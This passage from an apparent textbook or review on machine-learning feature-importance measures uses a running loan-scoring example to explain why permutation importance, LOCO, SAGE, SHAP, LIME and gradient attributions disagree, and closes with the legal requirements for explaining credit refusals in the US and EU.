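The advice can also become invalid over time. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise a balance of $4,000 to $14,000. At $5,000 a year, this takes two years, and the model might reject a 34-year-old with $14,000. Their explanation card for counterfactuals therefore gives the range in which the advice holds. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the card recommends savings of 100 marks. According to the card, larger savings would also work, but opening a checking account could undo the benefit,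 and changing jobs might alter the decision.

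## Does an importance score describe the model or the world?

Removing a bankruptcy from an applicant's record raises the loan model's score by 200 points, but it may do nothing for the applicant's ability to repay. Readers of importance scores often confuse three claims:

- *The model uses the feature.* Its output changes when the feature changes.
- *The feature helps to predict the outcome.* People who know it can predict better than people who don't.
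- *The feature causes the outcome.* Changing it in the world would change what happens.

Each can be true without the others. The tree that memorised serial numbers used a feature that doesn't predict repayment. A model with weights of 40 and 0 on two matching income columns doesn't use the second column, which predicts repayment just as well as the first. A fever helps a doctor predict flu, but lowering it doesn't cure the flu.

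Coefficients, gradients, LIME and SHAP describe a model's output, so they provide evidence about the model. Permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE also compare predictions with outcomes, so under certain conditions they provide evidence about the world. Impurity importance uses outcomes too, but only those of the training cases, where noise can look useful.

### From a score to an association

A feature can predict the outcome well by itself and still add nothing to the other features, as with the two thermometers. Ewald and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether a feature is predictive alone from the question of whether it adds to all the others. They also ask whether it adds anything to a chosen subset of the others, as a doctor might to find out whether some biomarkers could replace another. Each of these questions needs a different score.

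Permutation importance can be positive for a feature that is useless in all three senses. In one of their examples, x₁ and the outcome are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. The model is x₁ − x₂, so it always predicts 0. Its average squared error is 1, and no model could do better. Shuffling x₁ makes the prediction the difference between two unrelated values, which has a variance of 2. The error rises to 3, so x₁ has an importance of 2.

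A feature can also be useless alone but essential in combination with another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise (the *XOR* function). Given x₁ alone, the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two features together determine it.

The reverse happens if the outcome equals x₁ and x₂ is x₁ plus a little noise. Then x₂ predicts well by itself but adds nothing to a model that already has x₁. The table shows the feature's score on each measure under squared error. *Leave-one-covariate-in* (LOCI) is the fall in loss when a model with only that feature replaces a constant prediction.

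| Feature and situation | Permutation | LOCO | LOCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ in the model x₁ − x₂, outcome unrelated | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ in the XOR example | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₂ as a noisy copy of x₁ | 0 | 0 | Close to 1 |

Ewald and colleagues worked out what a nonzero score implies for each measure:

| Measure | What a nonzero score shows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The feature is associated with the outcome by itself | Among cases with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the others |
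| LOCI | The same | The model is the best possible for the loss |
| Conditional permutation | The feature adds information to all the others | The new values have the right distribution given the other features |
| LOCO | The same | Both models are the best possible |
| SAGE, conditional filling-in | The feature adds information to at least one set of others, possibly the empty set | The model is the best possible |

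They give no rule for SAGE values with marginal filling-in. The doctor who wants to know whether one blood test adds anything to three cheaper ones can find out most directly by training one model on the three tests and another on all four, then comparing their losses.

Independent features aren't enough to meet the condition for permutation importance, as the XOR example shows. The loan data don't meet it either, even though income and bankruptcy are independent among applicants as a whole. With noise of 50 points, about 96% of bankrupt applicants whose outcome is 500 have a high income, compared with 4% of non-bankrupt applicants with the same outcome. Both features are associated with the outcome, but we can't use the rule to infer this from their permutation scores.

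A score of zero is harder to interpret. Suppose self-employment makes outcomes more variable without changing their average. The best model under squared error does not use it, so its permutation importance is 0 even though it is associated with the outcome. A zero rules out an association only if the model is the best possible and the loss rewards correct probabilities for every possible outcome, as cross-entropy does. Permutation importance also requires independent features. Ewald and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of having the best possible model. For simple associations, they suggest an ordinary statistical test of independence, which needs no predictive model.

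### Two tests of the rules

Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest to predict bike rentals from 12 features, using 731 days of data. It explained 90% of the variance in new data. Permutation importance and LOCO both placed temperature and season among the top six features, but their rankings differed. Both rankings can be right, because permutation importance, unlike LOCO, also counts information that features share, as season and month do. If the forest is close to the best possible model, a positive LOCO score suggests that the feature adds information the other features lack. The paper gives two inconsistent lists of LOCO's top features, so the example is better evidence that the measures disagree than of what drives bike rentals.

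They also simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome was x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ plus noise. The feature x₃ was nearly the same as x₄, while x₁ and x₂ were nearly the same as each other and unrelated to the outcome. LOCI correctly found that x₃, x₄ and x₅ were each associated with the outcome. Permutation importance missed x₃, probably because the models relied on x₄ instead. It also flagged x₁ and x₂ as important in the linear model.

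LOCO and conditional permutation picked out only x₅, which the paper treats as the only feature that adds information to all the others. But by the paper's own equations, x₄ adds information too. Replacing x₄ with x₃, its best substitute, raises the squared error by about 0.02, compared with 2.01 for losing x₅. On a chart, x₄'s score would be about 1% of x₅'s, which is easy to mistake for zero.

### Would another accurate model give the same ranking?

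Several models often predict the same data about equally well while relying on different features. Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* is a 2025 paper on this problem in models of gene activity.

Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a range of scores instead of one. An analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by at most ε. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest permutation importance of a feature across this set. Fisher and colleagues measure importance as a ratio of losses, but the difference works the same way and is easier to compare with the earlier loan scores.

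For the loan data, take all linear models with the two features and the best intercept. A model with weights w on income and v on bankruptcy has a loss of

2,500 + (w − 40)² + 0.0196 × (v + 200)²

and its permutation scores are 80w for income and −7.84v for bankruptcy. A tolerance of 5%, or 125, gives these ranges:

| Feature | Weight | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 28.8 to 51.2 | 2,306 to 4,094 |
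| Bankruptcy | −280 to −120 | 942 to 2,194 |

The ranges don't overlap, so every linear model in the set ranks income first. Only a model with a loss at least 11% above the minimum could reverse the order. But if the lender has two identical income columns, their weights only have to add up to 40. Even among models with the minimum loss, the importance of either column can be anything from 0 upwards. If the analyst rules out negative weights, the range is 0 to 3,200.

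Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied a flexible class of models that reproduced its scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors, though they could still have had a smaller influence. Their conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relied on these features as much as COMPAS did.

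Later work lists near-optimal models directly. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.71 on diabetes data but −0.22 on bank data, where using the best 100 trees raised it to 0.64. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) collects near-optimal models from several families and plots every model's score for each feature, because the range of scores within one family may not cover the scores from another.

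### A proof that no ranking has every desirable property

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can't have all three of these properties:

- *Faithful:* if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- *Stable:* the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
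- *Complete:* the ranking orders every pair, without ties.

A feature ranking can't be complete, stable and faithful if two models order the features differently. Suppose salary scores higher than bonus in one model and lower in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking then has to put salary first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the second, where bonus scores higher. This proof has a machine-checked version in the proof assistant Lean.

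The argument requires two models that rank the pair in opposite orders, and correlation alone doesn't guarantee that they exist. The paper derives their existence from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a good model gives an equally good model with the opposite ranking. This condition nearly holds for two measurements of the same quantity, but not for correlated features with clearly different effects.

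The experiments support this limit. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, retrained models disagreed about the order of two features roughly half the time when their effects were equal, and never when the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, the paper reports 48% disagreement for the same 0.2 difference in one place and none in another, so it is unclear how much the effects must differ for the order to be stable. On real loans from Lending Club, all three correlated pairs kept their order in every model.

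Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

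That figure is the share of datasets in which the survey found a swap anywhere in the ranking, even between two features that hardly matter. The introduction instead describes it as the share in which the most important feature changes. Datasets with many features have more pairs that could swap. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

The seeds mattered because each tree used a random 80% of the rows and columns. Without this sampling, all 50 models trained on breast cancer data gave the same ranking. But rankings also changed when the team fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the cases. Fixing the seed therefore makes a ranking repeatable, but the ranking may still change with new data.

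An auditor who examines one fixed model can still get a faithful and complete ranking of its features. Instability across models matters when a lender retrains the model or treats its ranking as a fact about borrowers. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of pay and 25 models, the main reason for refusal depended on which model was used for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants.

### Averaging explanations or averaging models

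Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their mean absolute SHAP values, a method they call DASH. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of order changes among correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. To keep the risk of a wrong order at 5%, they calculate that an analyst needs about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the true gap between the two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of the gap from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei in the breast cancer data, Δ is only 0.15σ, and the formula gives about 120. If the features are truly equal, no number of models can order them and the right answer is a tie. Averages from a finite number of models are rarely identical, so in practice the analyst needs a significance test to decide when to report one.

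Paillard and colleagues instead average the models' predictions and score the combined model. The two approaches can give very different numbers. Suppose one model has weights of 140 and −100 on the two matching income columns, and another has −100 and 140. Their average has weights of 20 and 20. Each column gets these scores:

| Method | Mean absolute SHAP value | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
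| Average the two models' scores | 120 | 29,600 |
| Average the models, then score | 20 | 800 |

Averaging importance scores across models shows how strongly a typical model of this kind uses each column. These scores include effects that cancel out when the models are averaged first and then scored.

Averaging models has better support than averaging their importance scores as a way to learn what predicts an outcome. In simulations with neural networks by Paillard and colleagues, the bias that remained after averaging scores outweighed the gain in stability. In breast cancer gene data, averaging models also recovered more of the genes known to drive the disease. The clearest gains were for LOCO and SAGE, which measure predictive performance. DASH averages SHAP values, which don't use outcomes, so a feature could rank high in a stable DASH ranking without improving predictions.

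Neither average describes the one model used to refuse an applicant. A reason based on 25 models would probably stay the same after retraining, but it might not be why the lender's model gave this applicant a low score. Averages also hide how much a feature's importance varies between models, which model class reliance shows.

### Why a causal claim needs more than a score

An analyst can establish causal claims about a model by changing its inputs and observing its output, but these experiments don't establish causal claims about the world. Suppose that everyone with a bankruptcy had earlier lost a job, and nobody else had. The bankruptcy itself might lower an applicant's outcome by 200 points, or the job loss might do so and the bankruptcy have no effect. The lender's records would be the same in both cases, so the same training procedure would produce the same model, with the same coefficients,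 gradients, permutation scores and Shapley values. But clearing people's bankruptcies would improve repayment only in the first case.

All four kinds of measure have this limit, because they use only the model and the data. Fisher and colleagues show which assumptions would connect permutation importance to a causal effect. Take a yes-or-no treatment and a model that gives the true average outcome for every combination of features. Two further conditions are necessary:

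- *Ignorability:* among people with the same other features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with it or without it.
- *Positivity:* people with any given combination of other features have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

If p is the share of people treated and σ² is the variance that the features leave unexplained, the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before is

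1 + [p(1 − p)/σ²] × Σ [(average effect)² + variance of the effect across people with different features]

where the sum has one term for the treated and one for the untreated. If a bankruptcy lowers everyone's outcome by 200 points, the ratio is 1 + (0.0196/2,500) × (200² + 200²) = 1.63, exactly the permutation ratio from the loan model. In the version where job loss does the damage, the ratio is also 1.63 although the effect is zero, because ignorability fails.

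Even when the conditions hold, the ratio is a poor measure of a treatment's benefit. It has no sign, and it changes with how common the treatment is and how noisy the outcomes are. A treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half by the same amount can have a high ratio even though its average effect is zero.

A feature can also score highly because it corrects another feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses carbohydrate intake and blood glucose. In a simple version, a patient's glucose reading is the sum of disease severity and recent carbohydrate intake, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. The best model of severity is glucose minus carbohydrates. LOCO gives carbohydrates a score of 0.5 and glucose a score of 1. The carbohydrate score is correct about prediction, because knowing what a patient ate makes the glucose reading more informative. But someone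 who took the negative weight on carbohydrates for a causal effect would wrongly conclude that eating more of them makes the disease milder.

*cc-Shapley* avoids this by calculating what would happen if somebody set the glucose level instead of observing it. Carbohydrates then get a score of 0. The calculation requires a causal diagram that shows which variables influence which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates such a diagram from the data before dividing up the prediction. In both methods the causal information comes from the diagram, and estimating one requires assumptions. Caraker and colleagues note that several diagrams can fit the same observational data equally well. Missing variables, such as the job loss, are another problem, which *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) studies for importance scores across many good models.

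An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. If a court cleared the bankruptcies of a randomly chosen half of bankrupt applicants, the two halves would be alike on average in their job losses and everything else. A later difference in repayment too large to be explained by chance would be an effect of clearing the record.

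## Why do measures of the same kind disagree, and is the classification at fault?

Two measures of the same kind can rank a model's features differently, even when they use the same data. The table lists the importance scores for the loan model. The local scores are for an applicant with a high income and no bankruptcy, who scores 640.

| Kind | Measure | Income | Bankruptcy record | Ranked first |
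|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, model-specific | Coefficient | 40 | −200 | Bankruptcy |
| | Standardised coefficient | 40 | −28 | Income |
| | Impurity importance, three-split tree | 0.67 | 0.33 | Income |
| | Number of splits, same tree | 1 | 2 | Bankruptcy |
| Global, model-agnostic | Permutation importance | 3,200 | 1,568 | Income |
| | LOCO | 1,600 | 784 | Income |
| | SAGE | 1,600 | 784 | Income |
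| | Mean absolute SHAP value | 40 | 7.84 | Income |
| | Mean absolute LIME weight | 80 | 200 | Bankruptcy |
| Local, model-specific | Gradient | 40 | −200 | Bankruptcy |
| | Gradient × input | +40 | 0 | Income |
| | Integrated Gradients, average applicant as reference | +40 | +4 | Income |
| Local, model-agnostic | LIME | +80 | +200 | Bankruptcy |
| | KernelSHAP | +40 | +4 | Income |

Each of the four kinds includes some measures that rank income first and others that rank bankruptcy first. The ranking depends mostly on whether a measure reflects how rare bankruptcies are. The coefficient, the gradient and the LIME weights describe how a bankruptcy would change a score, so they don't depend on the fact that only 2% of applicants have one. Permutation importance, LOCO, SAGE and the SHAP values all do. For an applicant who does have a bankruptcy, all five local measures in the table rank it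 first.

Two of the results, the number of splits and gradient × input, come from how the model or its inputs are written down. Gradient × input gives bankruptcy a 0 because the lender records "no bankruptcy" as 0. If the lender recorded a clean record as c = 1 instead, the same model would be 400 + 40s + 200c, and gradient × input would give the clean record 200 points. The LIME and KernelSHAP scores would not change.

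LOCO and SAGE coincide only because income and bankruptcy share no information. They would differ for a lender with two matching income columns.

### How often practitioners meet disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used local methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that explanations disagreed. All but one thought that the sizes of scores could not be compared across methods. They paid attention to which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One of them described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

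The team turned these criteria into measures of agreement. Suppose one method's top three features are, in order, income, age and savings, and another's are age, income and job. They share two of the three features, so their *feature agreement* is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is 0. *Rank correlation* compares whole rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

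Krishna and colleagues compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) on COMPAS records with seven features, German credit records with 20, news sentences and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so chance variation should explain little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For the news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

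On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. The size of the regions scored may therefore affect agreement as much as the method does.

Some of these figures need a comparison with chance. The COMPAS test used the top five of seven features, and any two such lists share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. The news sentences had about 44 words, so random rankings would give a rank agreement of about 0.02. A score just below 0.1 is therefore low but still better than chance.

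The four gradient methods are all local and model-specific, but on COMPAS they fell into two groups. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but every pair of methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The loan model illustrates a likely reason. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure slopes, so a bankruptcy scores −200 for every applicant. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by a distance from a reference, so the score depends on the applicant.

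In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 researchers and engineers. In 68% of their answers, the participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They preferred KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7% of those that involved it. They often said they chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here, because an explanation that matches it can hide a fault like the one LIME revealed in the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

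According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered the problem at work. Seven used personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons show that methods of different kinds can agree better than methods of the same kind. On German credit records, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three versions of SHAP, including the model-specific TreeSHAP and the model-agnostic KernelSHAP, picked the same ten top features. LIME, which is also model-agnostic, picked only six of them. Two random lists of ten from the dataset's 20 original features would share five on average.

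*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found a similar pattern across a set of courses. Two model-agnostic versions of SHAP gave similar scores, while LIME's scores were far from those of every other method. The choice of method affected the scores much more than the model or the data did, but this need not be true elsewhere. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) used only SHAP, on models whose accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, and found that two models typically shared only about three of their top five features.

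Disagreement is sometimes small. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared its own method's global rankings with those of three versions of SHAP on five datasets, and the average rank correlations were between 0.91 and 0.93. The paper notes that similar global rankings don't show that the local scores match. Measures that share a formula can also disagree. *φ-Table* tested six global rankings derived from Shapley values, including marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and SAGE, on the same type of neural network, and their top five features could differ noticeably.

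Repeated runs of the same method can give different results, so an analyst should measure this variation before attributing a difference to the choice of method. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two runs of LIME on an unchanged model had a median rank correlation of 0.944. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP often give almost the same scores but different ranks, as expected when several features are nearly tied. Random variation of this size can't explain correlations near zero or below.

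*XALIGN* (2026) also found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed on the sign or size of a feature value's contribution. It recommends treating agreement among the three as a practical sign of a robust explanation. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both designed to compute Shapley values, so their agreement mostly shows that the software worked. LIME's agreement with either is better evidence of robustness, because LIME makes a different comparison.

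### Five choices behind a local score

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to five choices, which software often makes without telling the user:

- *Value function:* what the model's output counts as when some features are absent. Marginal and conditional filling-in are the main alternatives.
- *Reference:* what to compare the input with. For the model x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ if the reference is (0, 0), but 0 and 1 if it is (1, 0).
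- *Path:* the route from the reference to the input. From (0, 0), a straight line gives ½ and ½. A path that raises x₁ first and x₂ afterwards gives 0 and 1, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise.
- *Perturbation distribution:* which altered inputs count as near. In LIME, the width of the neighbourhood is part of this choice.
- *Conservation rule:* what quantity a network passes backwards and how each step divides it. CP-LRP and AttnLRP, for example, differ in how they divide relevance between attention weights and the information that the weights multiply.

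Most measures involve only some of these choices. Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path, for example, but no perturbation distribution.

The reference alone can explain why LIME and KernelSHAP disagree about the applicant with a clean record. Suppose the analyst makes KernelSHAP take all absent values from one applicant with a low income and a bankruptcy, who scores 360. KernelSHAP then divides a gap of 640 − 360 = 280 into shares of +80 and +200, the same as LIME's weights. The earlier results differed because the methods used different references, and neither was a mistake.

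The list leaves out the choice of how to treat interactions between features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three treatments. A *pure* effect is what a feature adds when no other feature is known, a *full* effect is what it adds when all the others are known, and a *partial* effect is a compromise between the two, such as the Shapley value. In the model 8·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), each feature has a pure effect of 2, a full effect of 4 and a Shapley value of 3. All three scores are local, model-agnostic and use the same filling-in, but only the Shapley values add up to the gap of 6 between the prediction and the baseline.

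Herbinger and colleagues build on this framework. They define disagreement as a difference between two measures of the same scope caused by how the measures fill in absent features or treat interactions. They also write that explanations are consistent when a model has no interactions and its features are independent. The loan model meets both conditions, yet a clean record can still score +4 or +200. The statement needs a further condition, which Fumagalli and colleagues include in a theorem for linear models. Filling in absent features from a single reference gives the same result as filling them in from the data if that reference is the average input.

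### Do surveys sort the same methods alike?

The definitions of the four kinds don't imply that measures of the same kind should give the same numbers. The classification would have a more serious fault if people couldn't apply it consistently, and there is some evidence that they can't. Søgaard examined ten taxonomies of methods for explaining neural networks. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of the six inconsistently. For instance, most of them called LIME local, but one called it both local and global.

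Søgaard proposed a stricter test, under which a method is global only if it fits parameters to a sample of data. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's internal states to find out what information they contain, is global by this test. Gradients stay local even if an analyst averages them over a million inputs, because averaging doesn't fit any parameters.

Classifying measures as local if they fit no parameters and global if they do works badly for feature importance. Permutation importance fits no parameters, so it would count as local even though it scores a feature over a whole dataset. LIME fits parameters to altered copies of one input, so it would count as global, yet Søgaard lists it as local. It is simpler to classify a measure by whether its scores apply to one prediction or to a dataset.

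Søgaard also objects that new models can change which methods count as "model-specific". A method that works on every existing model would become model-specific as soon as somebody invented a model it didn't suit. This is a problem for definitions that list the models a method works on, but not if the test is whether the method needs anything besides inputs and outputs.

Speith found that some taxonomies sort methods by how they work, others by the form of their results, and others by dimensions such as scope. A fourth group mixes these principles and lists "simplification", "feature relevance" and "local explanation" as separate categories. LIME belongs in all three, because it fits a simple model near one input and reports feature weights. In such cases, the inconsistency comes from overlapping categories, not from the distinction between local and global. Speith suggests a combined taxonomy,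 a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

Surveys also disagree about SHAP. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives it as an example of a global method, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists it as local, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes it as both. No single label fits, because the SHAP family includes measures from different categories. Besides KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, it includes DeepSHAP, a local and model-specific method that approximates Shapley values by working backwards through a neural network. Mean absolute SHAP values are global. A survey can avoid the confusion by classifying each procedure together with its output.

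Other methods fall between these categories. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) adds a *cohort* level between local and global for explanations of a subgroup. Bankruptcy's LOCO score of 38,416 among bankrupt applicants is a cohort-level measure. The paper also places *model class-specific* methods, which suit a family such as linear models, between model-agnostic methods and those for a single type of model, such as decision trees.

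The extra level of applicability matters when a team replaces its model. A lender who moves from a logistic regression to a neural network can keep using gradients, because both models have them, but one who moves from a random forest to a neural network can no longer use impurity importance. The label "model-specific" on its own does not distinguish these cases.

### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

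Statisticians also use "model-agnostic" for a different idea. Permutation importance is model-agnostic because the procedure works on any model, but its result describes whichever model the analyst chose. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define an importance that does not depend on any fitted model. It is a property of the population:

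importance of feature j = V(best possible predictor with all features) − V(best possible predictor without j)

Here V is a measure of predictive success, such as the share of the outcome's variance that a predictor explains.

Suppose again that real outcomes equal the loan model's scores plus noise with a standard deviation of 50. Their variance is 2,384 + 2,500 = 4,884. Leaving out income lowers the share of variance explained by 1,600/4,884 = 0.33, and leaving out the bankruptcy record lowers it by 784/4,884 = 0.16. Suppose a lender then uses a cruder model, 596 + 40s, that ignores bankruptcies. Bankruptcy has a permutation importance of 0 in this model, but its population importance is still 0.16 because the borrowers haven't changed.

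Nobody knows the best possible predictors, so analysts estimate population importance by training flexible models with and without the feature and comparing their losses. This is the same calculation as LOCO. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, show how far apart the two interpretations can be. Under squared error,

importance in the fitted models − importance in the population = D(model without j) − D(model with all features)

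where D is the mean squared difference between a fitted model's predictions and those of the best possible predictor with the same features. If the lender's full model gives income a weight of 30 instead of 40, its D is 10² = 100. If the model without income is perfect for the features it has, income's importance in the fitted models is 1,600 − 100 = 1,500. Two equally inaccurate models would give the right answer, because their errors would cancel.

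Zhao and Williamson compared an estimate of population importance with a version of LOCO that averages many models, each trained on a random subset of the cases and features. In simulations, the two agreed most closely when the type of model suited how the data were generated. In data on HIV's sensitivity to an antibody, the same three biologically relevant groups of features ranked among the highest on both measures.

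Their proof that the two agree in large samples requires each model's typical error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible models usually achieve this. They cite theory that the error of large neural networks shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d + 2)) for d features. With ten features, 1,000 times as much data would then cut the error by a factor of less than 1.8, but the proof requires a factor of more than 5.6.

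*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes a feature's importance in the population, its importance in the fitted model, and the estimate of its importance in the model from a finite sample. More test data improves only the estimate. If a linear model misses a feature's U-shaped influence, a million test cases will give a very precise estimate of the feature's low importance in that model.

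Population importance is global, but the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific measures doesn't apply to it, because it has no fitted model whose internals could be used. Readers who see "model-agnostic" in a statistics paper therefore have to check whether the term describes the procedure or the result.

### Further axes and the case for the two-by-two table

The distinction between sensitivity and predictiveness in *Rule of Thumb* could be another axis of the classification. In one of the paper's examples, a random forest gives a 30-year-old a 23.5% probability of diabetes. The person's age raises this probability according to SHAP but lowers it according to the paper's own method. Both can be right if setting someone's age to 30 tends to raise the forest's output, while 30-year-olds in the data tend to have other features that lower it.

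The distinction is useful, but it overlaps with the choice of value function. Conditional Shapley values also credit a feature for the information it carries about the others, so an income column with a weight of 0 can get half of the credit. "Predictive value" is also ambiguous, because *Rule of Thumb* measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, whereas SAGE and LOCO measure how much it helps to predict the real outcome.

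Adding every useful axis would make the scheme unwieldy. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to fill in absent features, three ways to treat interactions, and three things to explain (one prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the loss). That makes 27 combinations for single features alone, not counting the choice of path or conservation rule. Sokol and Flach's scheme has more than 30 dimensions, according to Speith.

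The two original questions are a good place to start because an analyst can answer them without any of this mathematics. The first is whether the reader wants to know about one prediction or about the model's behaviour in general, and the second is whether the analyst can see inside the model. The analyst also has to answer the first question before making the finer choices, because no choice of reference or path turns a global ranking into an explanation of one refusal. Herbinger and colleagues fix the scope before they compare two measures, because local and global explanations describe different things. Researchers still use both questions to organise new fields. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) sorts methods for analysing tissue images by scope, by access to internals, and by whether the explanation comes from the model's design or is post-hoc.

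Anyone reporting a score should also report the finer choices behind it, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for doing so. For the applicant with a clean record, the label "local, model-agnostic" fits both +4 and +200, while "Shapley value, compared with the average applicant" fits only +4.

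## Which kind of measure does each use call for?

A lender explaining a refusal to an applicant needs a local measure, because the applicant is asking about one score. A bank deciding whether to approve a model needs a global measure, because it has to judge how the model behaves for all applicants. In either case, the measure can be model-specific only if whoever computes it has access to the model's internals.

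### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule, which requires the written notice either to state specific reasons or to tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days and receive them within 30. Lenders must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

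The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, publishes an official interpretation of the rule. It doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the largest shortfalls. The average can cover all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For the loan applicant with a low income and a bankruptcy, who scores 360, the shortfalls are:

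| Comparison group | Income | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 196 |
| Applicants just above a pass mark of 500 (they score 560) | 0 | 200 |
| Applicants just above a pass mark of 600 (they score 640) | 80 | 200 |

The first row contains the applicant's Shapley values without their minus signs. The other rows also contain Shapley values, but use the applicants just above the pass mark as the reference. An attribution can therefore supply the reasons, and for an additive model it matches the official methods exactly. In a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points. The interpretation allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but a lender would have to show this similarity for its own model and reference.

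The reasons listed in the notice can depend on the reference group. If the applicant is compared with all applicants, the notice lists low income as a reason, even though a high income would have raised the score only to 440, below the pass mark of 500. The notice omits low income if the comparison is instead with applicants just above the pass mark.

Under guidance reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered and must not be vague or overly broad. This is a reason to avoid conditional filling-in, which can assign importance to a column that the model ignores. The most common mistake is to read the reasons as advice. Changing one of the factors cited may not reverse the decision, as the tests on home-equity borrowers showed.

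### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. The main ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

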